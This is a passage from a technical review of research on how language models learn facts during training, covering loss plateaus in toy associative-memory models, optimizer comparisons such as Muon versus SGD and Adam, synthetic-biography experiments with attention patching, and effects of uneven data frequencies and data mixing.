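The same equalizing effect helps with rare facts. In *Muon in Associative Memory Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed a single memory matrix with K facts of different frequencies. Under gradient descent, the loss on a fact with frequency p falls as about 1/(pt), so a fact ten times rarer takes ten times as long to reach the same loss. Under Muon without momentum, the loss on a fact falls as about Ke^(−t), whatever its frequency.

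They then made some of the labels wrong, which makes some loss unavoidable, and divided the facts into groups, with the frequency of the i-th group proportional to i^(−β). After T steps, gradient descent's loss exceeds the unavoidable loss by at least about T^(−(1−1/β)), and a well-tuned Muon's by at most about T^(−2). With β = 2, halving the excess loss at these rates takes four times as many steps for gradient descent but only 1.4 times as many for Muon. When they pretrained a model of about 100 million parameters, the loss also fell faster with more data under Muon than under SGD, though SGD is a weak baseline for language models.

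Wang and colleagues compared SGD, Adam and Muon using questions about more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. With all three optimizers, the model learned the facts about frequently appearing people almost perfectly. Muon did best on people who appeared rarely, followed by Adam.

They also trained a 160-million-parameter model on web text to test which matrices benefit from Muon. Switching only the value, output and feed-forward matrices from Adam to Muon gave 94% of the improvement in loss from switching everything. Switching only the key and query matrices gave 9%. The matrices that gained most are the ones that store facts in the associative memory models.

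Learning everything at once is a disadvantage when a task contains a rule to discover. Dragutinović and colleagues trained small networks to translate four numbers from any of seven input formats into any of seven output formats, using only 14 of the 49 pairings for training. Networks trained with SGD also got the unseen pairings right. Those trained with a simplified version of Muon fitted the training pairings perfectly but failed on the rest, because they had memorized each pairing separately.

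A two-layer transformer trained with the full version of Muon showed the same weakness. The task was to continue sequences that step around a cycle of eight numbers. Training covered steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and the test was a step of −2. The model handled −2 nearly as well as 2 after training with SGD, but did poorly on −2 after training with Muon. Dragutinović and colleagues argue that learning one component at a time acts as a curriculum, which pushes the network towards a shared solution before it can memorize.

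The factual recall task has no such rule, since no fact follows from any other, so speeding up the slower part can only help. *Muon Learns Facts Better* reconciles the two findings this way. Real text contains both facts and rules, so the stages that delay factual recall might still be useful elsewhere in the same model.

### Overlapping embeddings and limited data

The proofs about Muon and facts so far all assume orthogonal embeddings, which limit a d-by-d memory to d facts. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (Kim, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) uses random vectors instead, with the frequency of the i-th fact proportional to i^(−α). One step of Muon then stores about d^(1+1/(2α)) of the most common facts, while one step of SGD stores about d^(1/(2α)). For d = 1,000 and α = 1.5, that is roughly 10,000 facts for Muon and 10 for SGD, ignoring constants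 and logarithms.

This lead depends on very large batches, because a small batch contains few of the rarer facts. With about 32 examples per batch, both methods would store around 10 facts in their first step. The lead is also temporary in a simplified model of further training, where both methods approach the limit of about d² facts at the same rate once SGD has stored more than d.

*Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* adds a limit on the number of training examples. Its task is simpler than the "France, capital" task. Each sequence has L random tokens from a vocabulary of V, and one of them determines the answer. A marker vector flags that token, as if an earlier layer had already picked it out. The task has no relation, so training has no relation-only stage. The hard part is learning to attend to the flagged token.

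Training starts from zero weights and takes three steps of gradient descent:

1. A small step on the value matrix. Attention is still uniform, so this links each answer to every token in its sequence. The flagged token is always present with its answer, while the others vary, so its link is slightly stronger.
2. A large step on the key-query matrix. Because of that stronger link, attending to the marker improves the predictions, and attention shifts towards it.
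3. A large step on the value matrix again. Attention now picks out the right token, so the matrix can store the correct pairs.

The second step is the one that can fail. With N examples and random embeddings of dimension d, the model reaches nearly full accuracy if

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{VL^2}}_{\text{signal}}\ \gtrsim\ \underbrace{\frac{1}{N\sqrt L\,d\min(d,L)}}_{\text{gradient noise}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{N\sqrt{Vd}\,\min(d,L)}}_{\text{mean bias}}$$

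The signal is how strongly the second step turns attention towards the marker. Gradient noise comes from chance patterns in a finite sample. Mean bias arises because the token vectors do not average to zero, which gives some tokens extra attention regardless of their relevance. A feed-forward layer adds a third noise term, which shrinks as the layer gets wider.

Without a feed-forward layer, mean bias is the limiting term. If d is no larger than L, the model needs about √V·L²/d^1.5 examples, and d² must be at least about V for the pairs to fit. For a vocabulary of 10,000 and sequences of 5,000 tokens, ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives:

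| Embedding dimension | Weights per stored pair | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2,500,000 |
| 200 | 4 | 880,000 |
| 400 | 16 | 310,000 |

Smaller embeddings store more pairs per weight because they let the vectors overlap. But this overlap also adds crosstalk to the second step, so the model needs more examples to average it out. This trade-off disappears with short sequences because they contain few irrelevant tokens to interfere with attention, and even the smallest workable embedding needs few extra examples.

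Experiments with the three-step method agreed closely with the formula. When sequences were as long as the vocabulary and N grew roughly as V log V, the number of weights needed grew as V^2.02, compared with a predicted V². When N grew as V^1.5, the exponent fell to 1.42, compared with a predicted 1.32.

Much of the need for extra examples may come from stopping after three steps. The paper proves a lower bound on the number of examples needed by any method that relies on noisy measurements of the untrained attention layer's output. For the first row of the table, that bound is only about 5,000. When the model was trained with Adam for 16 passes over the same data, the embedding size it needed fell close to the minimum for storing the pairs.

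## Do full transformers learn synthetic biographies in the same stages?

Judging by the loss, they do. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a small but complete transformer on invented biographies, its loss on people's attributes fell to the no-knowledge baseline, stayed there for a long time, and then fell again as the model learned about individual people. The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people, as the idealized theory predicts for gradient flow. The cause of the plateau is less clear, because a full transformer has several parts that could delay learning, and Zucchet and colleagues used AdamW, for which the theory predicts that the plateau lengthens much less as people are added.

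### 64,000 invented people

Zucchet and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, invented 64,000 people. Each has a name, such as James Frida Zhu, and six attributes: a date of birth, a birthplace, a second city, a university, a major and a company. This gives 384,000 facts in total. In the toy task's terms, the people are subjects, the attributes are relations and the attribute values are answers.

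A biography states each attribute in one sentence, such as "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai," using one of 25 templates for that attribute. For each person, Zucchet and colleagues kept five of the 25 out of the training data and used them for testing, so the model can't pass the test by completing a sentence it has memorized about that person.

This precaution makes a large difference. Wang, Shang and colleagues (*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, 2026) trained a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on similar biographies of 100,000 people. When the training data had only one biography per person, the model predicted the first token of an attribute correctly 96% of the time in the training biographies, but only 15% of the time in new biographies of the same people. With five biographies per person, it scored about 95% on both.

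Zucchet and colleagues' model has eight layers and 44 million parameters. Unlike the linear toy model, it has softmax attention, feed-forward layers and trained embeddings, and it learns to predict every token of a biography instead of only the answer. Many of those tokens depend only on the template, so the average loss over all tokens would largely measure how well the model predicts the templates. Zucchet and colleagues therefore measured the loss on attribute tokens alone.

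### The no-knowledge baseline for biographies

If all the values of an attribute are equally common, its baseline is the natural logarithm of their number:

| Attribute | Possible values | Calculated baseline in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | about 74,400 | 11.2 |
| Birthplace | 800 | 6.7 |
| Second city | 800 | 6.7 |
| Company | 500 | 6.2 |
| University | 200 | 5.3 |
| Major | 100 | 4.6 |
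| Average | | 6.8 |

The average of 6.8 nats is for a whole attribute. An attribute often takes several tokens, so a loss averaged over tokens would be lower for the same knowledge.

Dates of birth account for more than a quarter of the total. A model that had learned everyone's university and nothing else about them would still have an average loss of 5.9 nats, so the loss can be only slightly below the baseline even when the model has learned one attribute completely.

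The same figures make a lack of storage space an unlikely cause of the plateau. The six attributes of one person add up to 40.7 nats, or about 59 bits. For 64,000 people that is 3.8 million bits, and the model has about 12 parameters per bit.

### Three phases

Training went through three phases:

1. The model learned which values each attribute can take and how common they are. The loss on attribute tokens fell to the no-knowledge baseline.
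2. The loss stayed on a plateau close to the baseline.
3. The model linked people to their attributes, and the loss fell below the baseline. In the same phase, it began to give confident wrong answers about people who were not in the training data.

Zucchet and colleagues note the match with the toy model. In Nichani and colleagues' experiment, every relation had D possible answers and the plateau was at ln D. Here the six attributes have different numbers of possible values, so the corresponding plateau is at the average of the logarithms of those six numbers.

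The theorem about the relation-only stage requires at least 8R√(2D) subjects. With six attributes and 74,400 dates, the minimum is about 18,500 people. The biographies cover 64,000, so they meet this condition, unlike the toy experiment. The theorem still doesn't cover this model, which has softmax attention and ordinary starting weights. It also assumes that attributes don't share answers, but here a city can be the answer to two of them.

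The plateau lengthened almost linearly with the number of people, so the model needed about the same number of encounters with each person before it started to recall facts.

Li and colleagues derived linear growth for gradient flow, but assumed that every fact has its own answer. In the biographies, thousands of people share a city or a major. The early growth rates in Nichani and colleagues' model cover this case too. If the answers to each relation are equally common, the weights start to grow at these rates:

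$$\text{subject: }\ \frac1S\sqrt{\frac1R-\frac1{|A|}}\qquad\qquad \text{relation: }\ \frac1R\sqrt{\frac1D-\frac1{|A|}}$$

Here |A| is the total number of answers. Doubling the number of people halves the subject rate, so it roughly doubles the time it takes to learn the subjects. It doesn't affect the relation rate, because the lists of cities, universities and majors stay the same. By this calculation, adding people should make the plateau longer without delaying its start.

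The phases persisted when Zucchet and colleagues varied their setup. The most informative check used Hawk, a recurrent model without attention. Hawk processes text one token at a time and keeps information from earlier tokens in a fixed-size state. Since it goes through the same phases, the plateau can't come from something peculiar to attention, such as its softmax.

Wang and colleagues also found a plateau in their Pythia model, in this case in its accuracy on the first token of each attribute. The plateau appeared whether each person had one biography, five, or a random number averaging five.

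### Replacing the attention patterns

To see what changes inside the model while the loss is flat, Zucchet and colleagues devised an experiment called attention patching. An attention pattern is the set of weights that determines how much each position takes from each earlier one. The experiment gives a new model the patterns of an older one and lets it learn everything else:

1. Train an ordinary model on the biographies and save copies of it at many points during training.
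2. Choose one saved copy and freeze it.
3. Create a new model with random weights. For every training text, run the frozen copy on that text and use its attention patterns in place of the new model's own.
4. Train the rest of the new model as usual, including its value matrices and feed-forward layers.
5. Repeat with other saved copies and compare how fast the new models learn.

When the new model used attention patterns from late in training, the plateau disappeared. To complete "James Frida Zhu is a native of", a model has to combine the parts of the name, retrieve what it has stored about that person, and move the birthplace to the last position. These steps depend on a recall circuit that works largely through attention. Late attention patterns already contain this circuit, so the new model only has to learn the facts.

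In the toy model with 16 subjects and four relations, the weights for "France" take about 394 units of time to reach a size of 1. Fixing the attention weight at 1 from the start would cut this to about 34 units for the association weights, estimated from their initial speed. They would grow steadily right away instead of multiplying from almost nothing, which would remove most of the flat stretch.

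But a new model learned more slowly with attention patterns from very early in training than with those of an untrained model. An untrained head spreads its attention fairly evenly over all positions, including the name. During the first phase, the model learns that words such as "native of" are followed by a city. The name doesn't help with that, so attention moves away from it.

For example, in a hypothetical text of 20 tokens, a three-token name gets 15% of evenly spread attention. If the first phase reduces that to 3%, the value matrix receives a fifth as much information about who the text describes, and the correction it gets from training is also a fifth as large. Linear attention doesn't have this effect because its weights don't have to sum to one, so attending to "capital" takes nothing away from "France". In this respect, the first phase can delay the third in a real transformer,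 but the two run independently in the toy model.

Zucchet and colleagues also found that attention to the name tokens rises during the plateau, which fits the patching results. The model is therefore changing in a useful way while its loss hardly falls.

The patching experiment shows that finished attention patterns are enough to remove the plateau, but it doesn't explain why the model takes so long to form them. Attention and stored facts develop together in ordinary training, so the late patterns come from a model that has already learned about these people, and some of the benefit could depend on that. Taking the patterns from a model trained on a different set of people would show how much of the circuit is general. The measured rise in attention to names is a correlation, so it can't establish cause and effect without the patching.

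### The same bottleneck in a task without facts

Attention can cause a plateau even when there is nothing to memorize. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a transformer with one attention head to add neighbouring numbers. Given a sequence of 16 numbers from 1 to 16, the model must repeat the first number, then give the remainder when the sum of each neighbouring pair is divided by 17. Every training step uses 256 newly drawn sequences, so memorizing them doesn't help.

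The model soon learned to copy the first number. It made no progress on the sums for a while, then learned them abruptly. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely fell, but the share of attention on the two numbers to be added grew. Over the whole run, that share rose from near zero to about 80%.

Gopalani and Hu then intervened during training. Multiplying the attention to the correct positions by 10 from the start made the model learn faster. Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 prolonged the plateau. They also retrained the model with some of its parts fixed at their final values:

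| Parts fixed at their final values | Plateau when the rest is retrained |
|---|---|
| Embeddings, key and query matrices | None |
| Embeddings and all attention matrices | None, and learning is slightly faster |
| Feed-forward layer | Still there |
| Embeddings and output layer | Still there |

This experiment resembles attention patching, but it also tests an already trained feed-forward layer. Using already trained attention removed the plateau, while using the trained feed-forward layer did not. The attention head was linear, so softmax did not cause the plateau. Behaviour was similar with softmax attention and with SGD.

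The addition result doesn't automatically apply to biographies. In the addition task, the model needs to learn only one rule, and the rest of the learning is easy once its attention is right. For the biographies, it must learn 384,000 separate facts, so the feed-forward layers have far more to learn. Still, the addition task produces a plateau without any rare subjects, so rare subjects aren't necessary for a plateau.

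### Three explanations of the plateau

The experiments bear on three accounts of what the model is waiting for. They overlap, but they make different predictions:

| Explanation | What has to happen before recall | Longer plateau with more people? | Do finished attention patterns remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow growth from a saddle point | Attention and association weights for each person grow together from near zero | Yes, linearly under gradient flow | Yes |
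| Too few repeated sightings | Each person recurs often enough for the model to separate that person's facts from everyone else's | Yes | No, because the number of sightings is unchanged |
| Errors don't reach the name | A recall circuit forms, so that corrections at the answer can change what the model stores at the name | Only with an added reason why the circuit forms more slowly | Yes |

Attention patching suggests that the plateau is not only due to how rarely each person appears in the training data. The new model with patched attention has no plateau, even though each person appears as often as before.

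The remaining two accounts describe the same mechanism in the linear toy model. The tiny attention weight for "France" slows growth near the saddle point and also keeps corrections from reaching the association weights.

The two accounts differ in a full transformer. Softmax attention starts out spread over all positions, so some of the correction reaches the name from the beginning. But the name has several tokens, and each can belong to many people. Neither "James" nor "Zhu" narrows down the birthplace much, so the model has to combine them before it can store anything useful about the person. The toy task doesn't have this problem because "France" is a single token.

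They also differ in whether learning about one person helps with another. In the toy model with one-hot embeddings, each subject has its own attention weight, so increasing the weight for "France" does nothing for "Japan". A recall circuit works for any name. If the circuit is the bottleneck, a model that has formed it on one group of people should learn about a new group with little or no plateau. Zucchet and colleagues report that starting training with fewer people leaves the model with more knowledge at the end, which favours a shared circuit.

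Even if the model uses the same circuit for everyone, that circuit could still take longer to form when there are more people. Attending to names only lowers the loss once the model has begun to link names to answers. With more people, each link is weaker after a given number of steps, so the training signal to attend to names is weaker too. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* found a similar dependence in a simpler task, where the signal that turns attention towards the relevant token shrinks in proportion to the size of the vocabulary.

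A combined explanation therefore fits best, in which the recall circuit is the bottleneck and the number of times the model sees each person affects how long the circuit takes to form. The explanation has to be slightly broader to cover Hawk, which has no attention and so can't form an attention-based circuit. Hawk has to learn to keep the name in its state until it has to answer, and training corrections have to pass back through that state.

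In the toy model, the plateau would also disappear if the association weights were already in place and only attention had to grow, because each kind of weight drives the other's growth. If the recall circuit is the bottleneck, having the associations already stored should help much less. Gopalani and Hu's test with a finished feed-forward layer suggests this is the case, but their feed-forward layer comes after the attention head and doesn't correspond to the toy model's value matrix. Running the same test on biographies would be more informative, but that evidence is missing.

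These accounts also differ on whether the early data are wasted. In a talk about the work, Zucchet said one implication is that the model forgets the data it sees early on, during the plateau. The model may forget the individual facts, but it keeps some of what it learns from those data, since the patching experiment shows that its attention improves over the same period. The linear toy model also keeps its progress on individual subjects, because their weights grow throughout the plateau.

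### What the model answers during the plateau

A loss at the baseline doesn't prove that a model ignores names, but Wang and colleagues also looked at the model's answers. They asked two copies of their Pythia model, one from the plateau and one from the end of training, to complete test sentences about many people. For each template, they measured how much the answers varied from person to person.

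During the plateau, changing the name in a template changed the model's answer less than it did at the end of training, as expected if the model relies mainly on the template. This supports the idea of a relation-only stage in a model far more realistic than a single linear attention head.

This is weaker evidence than the toy model offers. Nichani and colleagues' theorem concerns the probabilities of all possible answers, whereas Wang and colleagues measured only the variety of generated answers. A model that always answers "Chicago" would also show little variety, even if Chicago were no more common than any other city. Confirming the relation-only stage would require checking the probabilities of all 800 cities.

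Wang and colleagues explain the plateau by token frequency. They argue that by the time the model reaches the plateau, the weights for template tokens have settled, while those for name tokens have only begun to move from their starting values. Their single-layer theory also implies that attention favours tokens that narrow down the answer, which early in training are the template tokens. This agrees with Zucchet and colleagues' finding that early attention patterns are worse than untrained ones. But Wang and colleagues infer the state of the weights from their theory, and their comparison of the two copies measured only answers.

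The frequency argument also needs a correction. Wang and colleagues used 100 templates per attribute, so in the version with five biographies per person, each template appears in about 5,000 of the 500,000 training biographies, while each person appears in only five. But the model reads a name as several tokens. Middle names in this dataset are single letters, so the initial "C." appears in roughly 19,000 biographies, more than any one template. The full name "Sam C. Mowdy" is still rare, and the initial alone isn't enough to predict where he grew up.

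The model therefore learns the whole name late, even though some of its parts are very common. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain how a model combines several tokens into one concept. The toy models use a single token for each subject, so they match the biography experiments in the order and length of the phases but don't explain how a transformer recognizes a person.

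### Linear growth with the wrong optimizer

The near-linear growth of the plateau is the closest quantitative match between the toy theory and the biography experiments. The match is puzzling because Li and colleagues derived this growth for gradient flow, whereas Zucchet and colleagues trained with AdamW.

Under sign gradient flow, the idealized Adam, learning times grow far more slowly. In Li and colleagues' eight combinations of embeddings, the time to learn subjects never grows faster than (SR)^(1/4), apart from logarithms. In four of them it doesn't depend on the number of subjects, and in two it gets shorter as subjects are added. The table calculates what an increase from 8,000 to 64,000 people would do at a fixed learning rate, with six attributes:

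| Training method | Time to learn subjects is multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Gradient flow | about 8 |
| Idealized Muon | about 1.9 |
| Idealized Adam, depending on the embeddings | between 0.6 and 1.7 |

Zucchet and colleagues' result is much closer to the first row than to the last, so the match with gradient flow is not straightforward confirmation. Either something in real AdamW training restores the dependence on the number of people, or the linear growth has a different cause.

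Small batches could be responsible. A batch contains only some of the people, so a weight that matters for just one person gets no gradient from the facts in most batches. Suppose it gets a gradient of size g in one batch out of k. The ratio that sets the size of Adam's step is then

$$\frac{g/k}{\sqrt{g^2/k}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt k}$$

The weight moves at 1/√k of full speed. At a fixed batch size, k is proportional to the number of people, so learning time would grow with the square root of that number.

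If the gaps between a person's appearances are even longer, learning speed becomes proportional to the number of appearances, as in gradient descent. Adam's average of squared gradients covers roughly the last 1,000 steps at a common setting. When a person reappears after a much longer gap, the average has decayed to almost zero, so each appearance moves the weight by about the same amount however large the gradient is.

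This rough calculation gives growth between square-root and linear, with near-linear growth at the upper end. It applies only to weights that serve a single person, which real transformers rarely have, because people share name tokens and feed-forward weights. The predicted ratios still held with small batches when Li and colleagues trained their attention layer with practical Adam.

The recall circuit could also produce linear growth, because training pushes the model less strongly to attend to names when there are more people. The toy theory doesn't cover how AdamW would respond to that weaker push in a model with several layers.

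Varying the batch size would help separate these possibilities. If infrequent appearances under AdamW cause the linear growth, then increasing the batch size along with the number of people should keep the plateau at roughly the same number of steps. If the plateau still grows in proportion to the number of people, the cause is more likely to be how the recall circuit forms. Running the same comparison with SGD and Muon would show whether the optimizer changes how the plateau grows in a full transformer, or only how long it lasts at a given number of people. Li and colleagues' experiment with 8,192 people could show only the second effect.

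## Why do uneven data shorten the plateau?

When some people appear far more often than others, the model can build its recall circuit on the people who appear most often and then use it for everyone. Later, however, the model takes longer to learn the whole population, because the rarest people appear less often than they would in an even dataset. Zucchet and colleagues found both effects when they varied how often each person appeared in their invented biographies.

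### Sampling people by a power law

They put the people in a fixed order and drew the i-th one with a probability proportional to i^(−α):

$$p_i=\frac{i^{-\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{S}j^{-\alpha}}$$

With ten people, the first is 10^α times as likely to appear as the tenth. At α = 0, everyone has a 10% chance. At α = 0.7, the first person has a 25% chance and the tenth 5%, and at α = 1 the chances are 34% and 3.4%.

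The differences are much larger in the full dataset. A standard run has 64,000 people and 16,000 steps of 128 biographies, or about two million biographies in all. The formula then gives these expected numbers of biographies:

| α | Most common person | 32,000th person | Rarest person | Share of the top 1% of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 1% |
| 0.7 | 22,900 | 16 | 10 | 23% |
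| 1 | 175,900 | 5 | 3 | 60% |

Raising α from zero shortened the plateau, which was shortest at α between 0.6 and 0.8 regardless of the number of people. Above that range the plateau lengthened again, probably because of overfitting, as the model can learn the few people who dominate the data without forming a circuit that works for others. Zucchet and colleagues tried α in steps of 0.2, with one run per setting, so the minimum is approximate.

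The α with the shortest plateau doesn't always leave the model with the most knowledge. Late in training, the average loss over all people depends mainly on those the model learns last. A run would have to be 3.2 times as long at α = 0.7, and 11.6 times as long at α = 1, to give the rarest person the 32 biographies that each person gets in an even dataset. An uneven dataset is therefore better than an even one only if the plateau takes up much of the run. Consistent with this, the best α in the experiments rose when there were more people or fewer training steps.

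Extra biographies also do little to improve the model's accuracy on the people who appear most often. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes 360-million-parameter models pretrained on text containing invented facts. The models' accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures. By that rule, going from 10 to 20 biographies helps about as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000.

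### Starting with fewer people

Changing the distribution during training can avoid part of the trade-off. Zucchet and colleagues tested a warm-up schedule, which trains on a subset of people first and on everyone equally afterwards. Starting with a small group should shorten the plateau, and the even distribution should then help the model learn individual facts faster. The model ended up with more knowledge than it did with any fixed power-law distribution, especially when the population was large.

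With 128,000 people, the warm-up model reached 94.92% accuracy. But the best settings were long warm-ups with large subsets, so the model may have done well simply because it had fewer people to learn for much of the run.

To check, Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on only 83,000 people for the whole run. It scored 97.72% on those people but 63.26% on all 128,000, because it wasn't trained on the other 45,000. The warm-up model must therefore have learned most of the people added after the warm-up. The largest warm-up subset in the search had 32,000 people, so even if the warm-up model recalled every fact about them, it must have recalled at least 93% of the facts about everyone else.

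The model did so with less exposure to those people. In an even run of this length, the model trains on about 16 biographies of each of the 128,000 people. The longest warm-up in the search took half the run, leaving about eight for each latecomer. This is good evidence that what the model learns from one group helps it learn another, as the attention patching experiment also suggested.

### Do the toy models predict this?

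The theorems about staged learning assume that all subjects are equally common, so they don't cover uneven data, but the equations behind them still give some guidance. In Nichani and colleagues' linear attention model, a subject's weights start growing at a rate proportional to its share of the examples. If France appeared twice as often, its weights would reach a size of 1 in about half the time.

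For the biographies, the linear model therefore predicts a shorter plateau in the average loss when α is higher, because it learns the common people sooner. But at α = 0.7, only about 12,000 of the 64,000 people appear more often than in an even dataset. The model would learn the other 52,000 later than with even data, and the rarest person would take about 3.2 times as long.

The linear model also predicts that a warm-up wastes training time. A subject absent from the warm-up data gets no gradient, so its weights stay at their tiny starting values until the warm-up ends. Having learned the relations by then doesn't help either. But the warm-up does work, and the linear model probably fails to predict this because it has no recall circuit that subjects share.

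A toy model with shared attention does predict a benefit. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, gave a model T random vectors of d numbers each. The correct output is a fixed linear transformation of the last vector, so the model has to learn both the transformation and where to attend. Let w measure how far its weight matrix has moved towards the right transformation, and Δa how much higher the last position's attention score is than the others. Near the start of training,

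$$\frac{dw}{dt}\approx\frac{1+\Delta a}{T\sqrt d},\qquad \frac{d\Delta a}{dt}\approx\frac{w}{T\sqrt d}$$

The weight matrix and the attention both start at zero. The weight matrix has to improve first, because attending to the right vector doesn't help until the model can use it. After that, each speeds up the other. The length of the plateau is proportional to T√d, up to a logarithmic factor.

They then placed the same special vector in the last position with probability p. The plateau length became proportional to

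$$\frac{T\sqrt d}{\sqrt{p^2d+(1-p)^2}}$$

With d = 64, using the special vector in a fifth of the examples shortens the plateau by 44%. This also holds when the test contains no repeated vectors. The weight matrix quickly learns what to do with the special vector, which makes attention to the last position useful. Better attention then helps the matrix learn about all the other vectors.

The gain is temporary here too, because repetition leaves the model with fewer examples of everything else, which slows learning in the long run. Repetition also shortened the plateau in a two-layer transformer trained with Adam, but the formula no longer fitted closely.

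This toy model explains how progress on common items can spread to rare ones, but its task has a single rule to learn instead of thousands of separate facts. Uneven data don't help in this way when the model only has to store facts in a matrix. In Kim and colleagues' memory, which has no attention to train, one training step stores fewer facts when the power law is steeper. Muon should reduce this effect, given its advantage on rare facts in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

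### Practice at memorizing

The clearest evidence that memorizing some things makes others easier to memorize comes from random data, in which no sequence contains information about another. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained transformers on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits, drawn with α = 1.

Models needed fewer presentations to learn rarer sequences. In 12-layer models, the number needed was proportional to the sequence's frequency rank to the power −0.7. This held up to a certain rank, which was higher for larger models. A sequence that was ten times rarer therefore needed only a fifth as many presentations, so the model learned it after about twice as many steps instead of ten times as many.

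The rarer sequences also came later in training, so Nguyen and colleagues tested whether earlier training was the cause. They replaced the whole dataset with new random sequences after 40,000 steps. Accuracy fell to chance, then recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. The largest one-layer model learned some of the new sequences from a single presentation.

Part of the improvement came from attention. At many points in training, researchers copied the model, froze the copy's attention weights, and trained only its feed-forward layers on unfamiliar sequences. Copies from later in training learned these sequences better. This supports the idea of a reusable circuit, but the experiments didn't compare even and uneven datasets, so they don't show that uneven data produce the circuit sooner.

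### Celebrities

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, had earlier found that training data about well-documented people helps a model answer questions about obscure ones. They invented a "minority" group of 100,000 people with one biography each, and 100,000 "celebrities" with five biographies each, varying in wording and sentence order. They pretrained a model on both groups, then fine-tuned it on questions about the celebrities only. Its accuracy on questions about the minority was 86.8%, compared with 4.4% without the celebrities. With more realistic biographies written by a language model, adding the celebrities raised accuracy from 10.0% to 76.3%.

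This effect is only partly the same as the shorter plateau. A model that always reads the same biography of a person can memorize the text without linking each attribute to the name. For example, it may predict the employer from the date of birth and university that come before it. Tests of the model's internal vectors indicated that adding celebrities with varied biographies made it link the minority's attributes more directly to their names. These varied biographies therefore taught it a better way of storing facts, which it also used for the minority. Replacing the celebrities' biographies with ordinary text from Wikipedia and books did not help.

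Zucchet and colleagues never repeated a biography, so their model didn't have this problem. When they made a group of celebrities more frequent without giving them more varied text, the benefit was similar to that of a power law. Allen-Zhu and Li may have seen a larger effect because they combined frequency with variety.

### Repeated examples in arithmetic

Repetition can also shorten plateaus when there are no facts to store. Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, trained transformers to multiply two numbers of up to a million and give the remainder after division by 67. The models learned in sudden steps separated by flat stretches. Each run had 600 million training examples, but the number of distinct examples varied:

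| Distinct examples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 4.4% |
| 25 million | 40.4% |
| 50 million | 59.5% |
| 100 million | 5.4% |
| Almost all different | 3.0% |

Models trained on too few distinct examples overfitted, while those that rarely saw an example twice hardly learned. Mixing repeated and fresh examples worked better. When Charton and Kempe drew a quarter of the examples from a fixed set of 2.5 million and generated the rest afresh, 58% of the models reached 99% accuracy, compared with none of the 30 trained only on fresh examples. In a related task, finding greatest common divisors, choosing the repeated examples at random worked about as well as choosing them carefully.

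The arithmetic models failed to learn when each batch contained only repeated or only fresh examples, whereas the warm-up schedule worked for the biography models even though it began with the subset alone. The arithmetic model was also trained on exactly the same problems again, while the biography model was trained on new descriptions of the same people. The two effects may therefore have different causes.

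### Thresholds when facts are mixed with web text

In real pretraining, biographies make up a small part of the data, and the rest also takes up the model's capacity. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed synthetic biographies with web text. A 70-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing about 320,000 people when the biographies made up 25% of the data or less, but began to improve steadily above 30%. A 410-million-parameter model trained on biographies of 1.28 million people went from near-zero accuracy when biographies made up 30% of the data to 80% accuracy when they made up 40%. Similar thresholds appeared in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

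More training barely helped below the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the data, the smaller model saw each one about 3,000 times and still recalled almost nothing. In Zucchet and colleagues' control run, which had no web text, about 25 biographies per person were enough for 97.72% accuracy. A long plateau that ends after a fixed number of appearances can't explain this difference.

Gu and colleagues explain it by what the model gains from each bit of storage. Suppose the loss on web text falls with model size M as AM^(−γ). One more bit of capacity then lowers that loss by about AγM^(−γ−1). Using the bit for a fact that appears with frequency f lowers the loss by about f. When web text makes up nearly all the data, the fact is worth storing only if

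$$f>A\gamma M^{-(\gamma+1)}$$

A model may therefore fail to learn the biographies even if it has room for all of them. The threshold frequency for storing a fact falls as models grow, because larger models have already learned the most valuable patterns in web text. Gu and colleagues predicted from the web-text loss that the threshold would fall as a power of model size, with an exponent of 1.28. They measured 1.15 using 10,000 people who appeared with unequal frequency, so doubling the model's size cuts the threshold by more than half.

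If capacity is the limit, training on only some of the people can work better than training on everyone. Training on a random half of the 1.28 million people raised the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy on the full set from near zero to 37.46%. Training on 62.5% of them left accuracy near zero, because each person appeared too rarely. By this account, a warm-up would help only temporarily, because each person's frequency would fall below the threshold again once everyone was in the data.

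Results from pretrained models partly agree. Using Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of frequency, Gu and colleagues found that larger Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 models could generally answer questions about less popular subjects. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports that frequency best predicted whether models learned updated facts in continued pretraining, and that models barely learned updated facts about rare entities. But *LMEnt* (2025), which follows facts through pretraining, found that models also learned some facts that appeared ten times or fewer and forgot some that appeared more than 1,000 times.

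## Do the same stages appear in real pretraining?

Real pretraining shows parts of the pattern. Language models learn short-range statistics before long-range ones, and common facts before rare ones, as the toy models suggest. But no published study appears to have measured the relation-only stage directly in real pretraining, and whether it occurs can't be determined from loss curves.

### What a real test requires

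A test needs checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) from a pretraining run with public data. Most studies use Pythia or the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. The test should group facts by relation, because capitals and official languages, for example, have different no-knowledge baselines.

At each checkpoint, researchers would then measure the total probability the model assigns to answers of the right type, such as all capitals. They would also measure how much the probability of Paris increases when the prompt names France instead of another country. During a relation-only stage, this total would be close to 100% and the increase close to zero.

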